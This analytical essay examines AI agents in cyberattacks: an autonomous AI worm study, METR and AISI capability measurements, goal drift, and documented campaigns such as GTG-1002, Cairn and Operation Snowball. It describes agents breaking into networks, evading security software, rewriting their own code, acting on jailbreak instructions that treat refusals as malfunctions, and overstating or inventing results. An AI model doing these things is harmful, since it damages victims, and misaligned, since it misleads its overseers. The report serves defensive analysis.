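
Much of the worm was still scripted. Its scaffold divided the attack into eight phases, checked that each was complete before the next began, limited the steps in each, and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing. Ready-made tools did most of the work of copying the worm to a new machine. Guan and colleagues report that a simple loop without this structure fails quickly because the model loses track of its objective. The worm generates its methods but not its operations, and it has no strategic-level objective because, like older worms, it only spreads.

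The test conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine could be broken into and could be reached from every other machine, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any program that watches for suspicious behaviour. The paper states that the trials do not measure whether the worm could find rare weak machines in a well-defended network or survive active monitoring. The worm's models ran on a shared pool of processors rather than on captured ones, which may have made it spread faster. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own model on a captured machine in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

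Real networks are messier than this one, as Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, argues in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. But the researchers also left out every feature that would have helped the worm avoid detection. The experiment is good evidence that a small model in a well-built scaffold can devise attacks for machines it has not encountered before. It is still unknown how such a worm would fare against a security team looking for it. The work is a preprint, and the researchers have withheld the worm's code, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the trials.

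### What scripts still do better

The worm needed about five days to reach half of the test network, because every target required hundreds of calls to the model. Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, was 376 bytes long and infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes.

Scripted malware is small because it carries only its rules. Stuxnet, unusually large for its time, was about half a megabyte and could work in a plant without an outside connection. An agent that carries a capable model needs many gigabytes of storage and an expensive processor. Otherwise, it has to connect to a model on someone's server. CLOSEDQUORUM is 16.4 megabytes, not counting its four models.

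Once a script is written, further copies cost almost nothing to run, but an agent needs inference for as long as it operates. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per infection at zero because their worm is meant to run on stolen processors, but the victims then pay for the computation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Symantec likewise point out that running a model always costs someone money, in their case discussing an agent that looks for other people's unprotected models to use. Stealing computation also requires victims with suitable hardware, and in the Toronto network five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor.

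Scripts are also predictable. Attackers can rehearse one on a replica of the target and expect it to behave the same way in the real attack, which matters to a state that wants to break one kind of centrifuge and nothing else. An agent might instead decide during the attack that the power supply is an easier target.

Attackers can combine agents with scripted malware. In the agent that Symantec found, the model plans the attack while ready-made modules do the scanning and exploitation. An agent could also spend a week working out where to release a fast worm that follows a fixed script.

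### Whether the difference is one of degree

Horwitz sees AI worms as a development of automated malware and lateral movement, which security teams already understand, rather than as a new category of risk. There is good support for this view. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces autonomous discovery and exploitation of flaws back to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, years before agents were built on language models. Attack frameworks can already run through large libraries of prepared attacks. The programs described above also form a fairly smooth series, from PROMPTSTEAL, which uses a model to word a command, to the Toronto worm, which uses one to devise most of an attack but not the order of its phases.

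One way to test the claim is to close every route the author wrote down and see whether the program can still succeed. A scripted worm with *k* fallbacks has no chance on a machine where defenders have closed all *k*, and adding fallbacks only gives them more to close. An agent's chance on the same machine may be poor, but it stays above zero as long as some other weakness remains. The Toronto results fit this. The worm exploited published flaws about as often without a standard library of prepared attacks as with one, and it also succeeded against careless configurations for which no ready-made attack existed.

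Agents change the defender's task more than the sceptics suggest, although the sceptics are right that the share of decisions left to a model can rise gradually. A hospital facing a worm with six fallbacks instead of four has two more known methods to defend against, but if it faces an agent, it has to find weaknesses in its own network that nobody has listed.

### Defences that depend on fixed behaviour

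The most obvious of these is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. Polymorphic malware had already weakened signatures that match code. An agent also weakens those that match a sequence of actions, because it may act differently on each machine. But its scaffold is still ordinary software, which must contain or fetch instructions for the model and an address for reaching it. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM by searching for such traces. Help Net Security reports that, according to Google, the frameworks it saw in real intrusions "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The Toronto worm repeatedly reused stolen passwords across machines and contacted its other copies in a recognisable way, but it had not been instructed to be discreet.

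Patching still works against any weakness it repairs, but patching a short list of flaws is no longer enough. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the Toronto project, explains that defenders could stop older worms by fixing the particular flaws those worms exploited, but now have to anticipate all the weaknesses a device might have. Some of these weaknesses, such as a password that an employee uses everywhere, are not software flaws, so no vendor can patch them.

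CLOSEDQUORUM chooses its next action by querying commercial AI services that many offices use legitimately, so blocking the attacker's command-and-control servers would not prevent it from making that choice. A hospital could still investigate why a computer in its billing office contacts four of these services in turn.

A single kill switch works only if every copy obeys the same rule. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, checked on each machine whether a certain web address answered, and stopped if it did. A security researcher registered the address and the outbreak faded. An agent that relies on one commercial account has a similar weak point, but the Toronto worm does not. Its copies can send their queries to another captured processor when one disappears, and surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines. Researchers at Anthropic expect that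 worms running small models on household gadgets would also have no central switch, though they would take days to copy themselves, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). That estimate is rough, rests on one past network of hijacked devices, and has had no independent check. A stop rule inside the agent's own code is also unreliable. The Toronto worm rewrote its code several times after failed attempts, so the researchers studying it put their containment controls outside the machines it could reach.

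Defences that limit what any intruder can reach work better against such agents because they do not depend on predicting what the intruder will do next. If the billing office's computers cannot connect to the laboratory or the scheduling server, an agent has fewer possible plans, however capable its model is. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks in this way and checking identity at every access request, and they describe their own undivided network as a worst case.

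Analysts also learn less from a captured agent than from a captured script. An analyst who has read a whole script knows everything it can do. Symantec's researchers set up a decoy AI service, and when the agent tried to use it, they obtained its complete instructions, with about 74 tools. From these they learned what the operators wanted and which tools the agent had, but not the order in which it would use them against a particular victim, because the model would have chosen that order during the attack.

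## How long agents can hold to an objective

An agent that works out its plan during an attack can lose track of the plan, misread its own notes or switch to an easier goal, and a campaign of several months gives it thousands of chances to do so. A worm with fixed rules cannot drift from its objective in this way, because it only executes those rules.

### What a long campaign demands of an agent

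In the earlier example, a spy service wants to know a country's position before trade talks open. An agent given this objective first has to divide it into operations small enough to finish and check. It might list the ministry, the ministry's law firm and two industry associations, and start by finding out who handles the drafts in each. Mistakes at this stage can waste a lot of later work. If the agent leaves out the law firm, it could spend a month in offices that never see the drafts, even if it makes no further mistakes.

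A long-running agent has to keep records that outlast its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The scaffold condenses older material into summaries and later condenses the summaries. If each round preserves a given fact with probability 99 per cent, the fact survives 100 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The scaffold can repeat the objective in full at every turn, but it can't repeat everything the agent has learned, such as why it stopped writing to a particular clerk in the second week.

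Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the agent has to discover, give some idea of how much an agent's performance depends on these records. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the same Astra model scored 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 per cent with software that discarded it after each move. Unlike these games, which are closed worlds with fixed rules, a real network changes while the intruder is in it.

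Networks often give no error message when a plan fails. A stolen password may work but open an account that lost its access rights last year. The draft the agent copied may be an old version, or a decoy that the ministry's security staff left for intruders to find. An agent that doesn't check will record a success and base the next month's work on it. When it notices the mistake, it has to go back to the last result it confirmed and choose a different approach.

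Sub-agents make all of this harder, because the coordinating copy sees only what they report. A sub-agent told only to get into the mail server has no reason to avoid a noisy attempt that would endanger three quieter operations in the same building. The coordinating copy has to explain the reason for each task when it assigns it, and has to notice when two reports contradict each other.

### Compounding error

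If a plan has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *s*, and a single failure ruins the plan, the chance of finishing is *s*ⁿ. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right would have about a 13 per cent chance of finishing a 200-step plan (0.99²⁰⁰).

If the agent repairs a share *r* of its failures, each step ruins the plan with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*). Repairing nine failures in ten lowers that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and raises the chance of finishing 200 steps to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. An agent that notices 95 per cent of its failures and fixes 95 per cent of those it notices would repair about nine in ten. Over 2,000 steps, however, the chance of finishing falls back below 14 per cent.

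The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which makes repair look easier than it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks that had mixed results. An agent that always fails at a task needs another route, and a hardened network has fewer of them.

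Some steps also allow only one attempt, because an agent cannot withdraw an alert that a defender has already read. Suppose that 20 of the 200 steps each carry a 2 per cent chance of an alert that gets the intruder removed. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, and the chance of completing the whole plan falls from 82 to about 56 per cent. Better repairs cannot raise the chance of completing the plan above 67 per cent, and they may lower it, since every repeated login adds a log entry.

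An intruder's chance of staying hidden also falls over time. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of finding it on any given day, it has about a 40 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁰) of staying hidden for 90 days, however skilled it is at everything else.

When one victim detects an agent with a broad aim, the agent can move on to the next, so detection ends the operation but not the campaign. Moving on helps the agent less when defenders share information. If the first victim publishes the addresses and methods the agent used, the agent's chances fall at all the other victims at once. Where nobody reads the alerts, as on many hospital networks at night, the agent can retry steps that would otherwise allow only one attempt.

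### What METR's time horizons measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the time, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

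To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security to do the tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. For any other success rate *p*, METR (2026) gives the horizon as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

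The slope matters a great deal for campaigns. The HACCA report quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, as 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 55 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points imply a slope *β* of about 0.7, and on the same curve the 95 per cent horizon is about six minutes. METR does not publish horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. The six-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it suggests that such an agent could do very little with near certainty.

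A twelve-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is new to the job, such as a freelance contractor, and would need longer than a colleague who already knows the system.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR gave an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer. The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the suite was running out of tasks that models failed. The lengths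 of the long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

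The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Breaking into a computer is more like the tasks the models do well, since a password either works or it doesn't. But an agent choosing which of four organisations to spend a month on has to rely on judgement, as it would when designing an evaluation.

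In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the measure shows almost nothing of substance about the real world. He relies partly on differences between test tasks and real ones that METR's own researchers had acknowledged. The test tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An intruder faces a defender, has a limited supply of stolen passwords, and may get only one chance at a closely monitored server. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the tasks do test whether an agent can find and correct its own errors over many hours, which campaigns require. But the horizons are very little evidence of how well an agent handles steps it cannot repeat.

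Figures from ordinary work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50 per cent horizon on this work would be about three hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can hack unsupervised for a week.

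### From single exercises to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures horizons for cyber security. It gives a model a set of security tasks, caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word-sized pieces of text a model reads and writes), and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI could no longer tell whether the trend had steepened or the two models were exceptions.

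Exercises of this kind test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out many steps in sequence. In The Last Ones, a 32-step range, the agent has to take over a small corporate network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use during the attack added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of that gain levelling off.

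The Decoder reported that in an early round of tests, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. By mid-May the totals were six and three, and Mythos Preview had also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and six successes are consistent with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent.

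An agent that completes a 32-step range in most attempts could still be far from reliable in a longer campaign. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 60 per cent chance of completing them would mean that each step succeeded, after any repairs, with probability 0.6^(1/32), or 98.4 per cent. At that rate, a 200-step plan would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. This is a simplified calculation, because the steps are not equally hard and an agent learns about a network as it goes.

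AISI published results from a harder range on 1 December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a fictional company's network, called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in and whose design was reviewed by security specialists. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. The range had taken five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the fastest solution took just over five hours.

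The running times matter more for persistence than the success rates do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median running times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. During that time, without help, the agents formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines and repaired their own tools. Agents need these abilities to repair errors during a long run.

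AISI accidentally made part of the task easier through a network configuration error, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they had no login details. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the goal was a single operation. AISI still calls its results a lower bound, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve them.

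The ranges are weakest as a test of whether an agent can avoid detection. AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to what the agents did. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. An agent that a bank's security team would catch could therefore operate undisturbed for months at a company without such a team.

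### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions gradually depart from its original objective. This can happen even if the agent does every task well. It is harder to detect than an ordinary failure because each action may look sensible next to the previous one.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to their goals in a simulated trading environment. Each agent received a goal in its initial instructions and then faced pressure from competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue the pattern of earlier actions as the record got longer. An agent that has spent three weeks collecting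 passwords may therefore keep collecting them even when the attacker's objective requires a different step.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, are easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it stopped managing the business coherently, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and the agents rarely recovered. In one run, the model concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing two-dollar fee to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

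Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy consumed 73.1 million tokens, more than three times the length of a Vending-Bench run if the two counts are comparable, and all twelve runs reached the original goal. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run such an agent, but Zero Energy set one precise goal that the agent could check, and offered no easier goal to pursue instead. A strategic aim such as "Ten million by December" has many substitutes that are easier to count, including machines captured and ransom notes sent.

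An operator can reduce drift with little effort by having the scaffold restate the objective, or by running a separate copy of the agent that compares each week's actions with the objective. The Toronto worm's fixed phases served a similar purpose. These checks work best when the objective is specific. If it is as broad as "weaken this country's shipping industry", the checker can approve almost any action that affects a port. Drift doesn't necessarily protect the victims, because the agent keeps any passwords it has already obtained.

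### When a one-month horizon might arrive

The HACCA report takes a 50 per cent horizon of one month, or 192 working hours, as a rough threshold for a system that could run a whole campaign by itself. If the present horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, the threshold is *d* × log₂(192/*h*) months away. The report estimates late 2028 using METR's software tasks as a proxy for the work of keeping an agent running, and mid-2030 using AISI's cyber tasks as a proxy for the attack. Newer measurements move both dates earlier.

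| Basis | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date for 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, HACCA report | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Software tasks, Mythos Preview | 16 h, spring 2026 | 4 months | 3.6 | Mid-2027 |
| Software tasks, GPT-6 Astra | About 40 h, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.3 | May 2027 |
| Cyber tasks, HACCA report | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Mid-2030 |
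| Cyber tasks, faster doubling | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |
| Cyber tasks, Mythos Preview | 12 h, spring 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.0 | Late 2027 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | About 3 h, October 2026 | 7 months | 6.0 | Spring 2030 |

The cyber row for Mythos Preview uses the length of the longest task in AISI's suite as the model's horizon, and the 4.7-month doubling time is based on horizons at 80 per cent success. The seven-month doubling time for OpenAI's research tasks is a cautious estimate. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which suggests that their horizon doubled at least once in that time.

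The table's dates span three years, mostly because the kinds of task differ. Trends on benchmark tasks with clear answers give 2027 or 2028, and those on ordinary work give 2030. Hacking probably falls between them. All the dates assume that exponential growth continues, and a new doubling time can quickly make them obsolete, as happened to the HACCA report's dates, which were sensible when the researchers calculated them.

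Half the attempts at a one-month task would still fail at that point. If success rates fell with task length as they did for GPT-5.2, reaching a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success would take almost three more doublings, or about 11 months at the fast rate, until mid-2028. Extending the campaign from one month to six would take 2.6 more doublings, or about ten months. With doubling times this short, a much stricter standard delays the date by only about a year.

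The larger uncertainty is about skills that neither set of tasks covers. The HACCA report names long-term operational security (staying hidden and untraceable for months), coordinating many agents, and changing strategy when an opponent responds. A system that needs all of these skills will arrive only when the slowest to develop is good enough, and nobody has published a doubling time for staying hidden. The 2027 dates are best read as estimates of when an agent could do a month's technical work on an unmonitored network.

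An operator can already split a month-long task into four week-long ones by reading the agent's notes every Friday, correcting the plan and restating the aim. According to METR's latest figures, the best models can handle tasks of about a week. Connecting one week's work to the next requires some of the judgement that the agents lack, but it takes only an hour or two of the operator's time.

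## What recorded campaigns show about human supervision

Investigators have documented several campaigns in which agents did most of the technical work. In all of them, a person had decided beforehand whom to attack or what kind of harm to do. The campaigns differ mainly in how often that person intervened afterwards. In 2025 operators approved each dangerous stage of an intrusion, but by the autumn of 2026 some typed a line or two and left the agent to work for a day.

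In August 2025, Anthropic published a case in which a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) describes a file in which the attacker gave the agent a cover story, attack methods and rules for ranking victims. The article credits the agent with "tactical and strategic decisions". The agent did help to work out how much each victim could pay, but setting a ransom is a decision within an operation, and the attacker had already settled on extortion and on how to pick the victims. Anthropic later stressed that people had directed these intrusions.

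### Approval at each stage: GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Their framework ran copies of Claude Code against several targets at once. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tried stolen passwords. The framework kept a record of each intrusion so that the agents could resume it over several days. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Anthropic does not say how long the whole campaign lasted.

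In each intrusion, the operators kept three decisions: whether to go from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into the network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours, and an operator then spent 2 to 10 minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and an operator then reviewed the results for 5 to 20 minutes. Operators therefore accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the time in these examples, but they could still stop any intrusion before the attack began.

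Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of their requests. The company does not publish the calculation, so outsiders can't check it. At its peak the campaign produced several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one.

The copies of Claude doing the work did not know the campaign's aim. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. If the group had a strategic objective, only the operators and perhaps their superiors knew it.

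The operators also had reason to keep reviewing the work because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The approval points therefore let operators check Claude's results as well as direct the campaign. An operator who skipped them would have risked basing the next stage on an intrusion that had never happened. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

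Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. It also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it could not tell what those teams did or how much they relied on other agents.

In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that public frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the same scaffold. One group in the report, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, the group's agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it without asking anyone, repeating the process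 after the next detection. This task can continue for as long as the campaign does, but it is narrow, and people had chosen it.

### An agent that changed its own target: Hermes and DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model inside Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold. The attacker sent instructions through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered one attack session by the agent, from 7 May 2026, and found no input from the attacker after the initial task.

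The agent began with a published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet, one of them running a vulnerable version, but the owner's configuration prevented it from breaking in. The agent concluded that there were few installations and probably none it could exploit, so it decided to look for a more widely used product. It compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, partly because programmers had given the published attack code so many stars.

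A search service listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack required a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent tried more than 50 other targets with the same result, and the recovered record ends there.

The figure of more than 460 targets in Unit 42's report combines the agent's attempts with those the attacker made by hand. All the confirmed damage came from the manual work, in which the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers of a different kind. The attacker also spent several days on a government body in Malaysia and took more care there to hide the source of the attack. The agent had been trying Chinese systems more or less indiscriminately. The attacker seems to have given the agent the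 targets that mattered least.

Unit 42 nevertheless calls the agent's workflow a functional, end-to-end offensive capability, and argues that it failed only narrowly because it would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings, though the same could be said of most failed attacks. The claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes also seems high for a sample of 100 addresses. The session does show the agent abandoning an unpromising line of attack and choosing new software and new victims without being told to, whereas a person made that choice in GTG-1002.

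The agent also revealed the campaign. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including access keys, target lists and the agent's own session logs. The attacker was otherwise fairly careful and had emptied the folders of attack code after use.

### One short instruction per target: the Cairn campaigns

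Cairn is an open-source platform that coordinates several agents working on one problem. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) quotes the security company NorForge on how attackers use it: "Give it a target and an objective". From around 2 October 2026, NorForge researcher Snorre Fagerland found about two dozen Cairn installations that attackers had left open to the internet, and he watched some of the break-ins as they happened.

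The most active attacker, another Chinese speaker, had started on 25 September. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports that in about three weeks the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and succeeded at more than 100. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the preferred methods. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the task was to run code on a website without signing in, and the purpose was to gain lasting access to shopping and payment systems that could later be used to steal money.

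A successful break-in took about 23 hours on average, and Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* reports that some tasks ran for more than five days. At that average, 100 successes took 2,300 hours of work. Over three weeks, that is four or five successful intrusions under way at any moment, not counting more than a thousand failures. One person could hardly have followed them all. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, but after seeing the logs, he concluded that nobody had needed to follow them.

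In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main web application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel open to the internet, with a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had used the flaw to take control of the server. The run was long and the plan changed several times, but this was a single operation against one company, in a campaign of some 1,200 such operations. The person who started them had already chosen shops as the victims and decided what access to their payment systems was for.

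Reuters independently reviewed the Cairn activity and identified victims, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Deere said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign of access to sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate product-support site, and Cummins was investigating. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the attacker had taken. The campaign shows that agents can get into many ordinary websites unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence that they can do anything valuable once inside.

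The operator's strategy is easier to see in a second group of attackers that Unit 42 documented on the same platform. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, with unauthorised access or data theft at ten. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Cairn then chose and ran one action at a time, adding each result to its list of facts, until it judged the goal met, ran out of options or was told to stop. Runs lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

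Seven of the targets belonged to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four worked in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the operator was collecting intelligence for China. The evidence for this is the operator's choice of targets. An analyst who saw only one of the 25 runs would see an agent looking for a way into a website, with no sign of what connected it to the other 24.

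The operator did other work as well. For one supplier of semiconductor equipment, the task already contained the addresses of remote-access systems and shared passwords for several sites, so somebody had gathered intelligence beforehand. When a cheaper model failed against a target, the operator tended to try again with a stronger one. Help Net Security also mentions that the attackers overwrote a live ballot document at a body that sets industry standards. This would be an odd goal for a spy, since it invites attention. An agent may have been testing whether it could write to the file, though a person could have had some reason to overwrite it.

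*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes another system with the same arrangement as Cairn. That system passed short objectives to agents with tools and shared files. According to the report, the AI organised the work, but the break-ins themselves still relied on conventional means.

### Checking in from time to time: Operation Snowball

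In the longest of these campaigns against a single network, a DeepSeek model spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, found the attacker's unprotected working directory, which contained more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's reports. The model had very long instructions, which required it to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals.

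Some of the operator's messages were just "Go on" or "Stop". Others gave the agent a range of network addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits, or followed up on the weaknesses it had listed. Naming a network range gave the agent much more direction than "Go on", which left almost every decision to it. The three exclusions suggest that the operator knew something about particular machines or feared that touching them would raise an alarm.

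The agent dealt with setbacks alone between the operator's messages. When security software blocked one attack, the agent changed its approach, and when the software blocked a tool for carrying traffic out of the network, the agent wrote a replacement. The two-week campaign consisted of about five sessions a day, and somebody or something had to connect them. Anna Pham, Malbear's founder, gives the operator a larger part in this than the short messages might suggest, saying in Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* that the operator mostly reviewed progress and set the next objective.

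The same article reports that the instructions presented the attack as a video game. A server was worth up to 50 points and the victim's security platform 2,000, and the agent had collected 3,725 points when Pham found it. A score is an easy way to keep an agent working towards one goal across 70 sessions, but it also replaces the operator's purpose with something easier to count. An agent pursuing points would attack the security platform even if a patient intruder would leave it alone, so an operator who used such a score would have good reason to keep checking on the agent.

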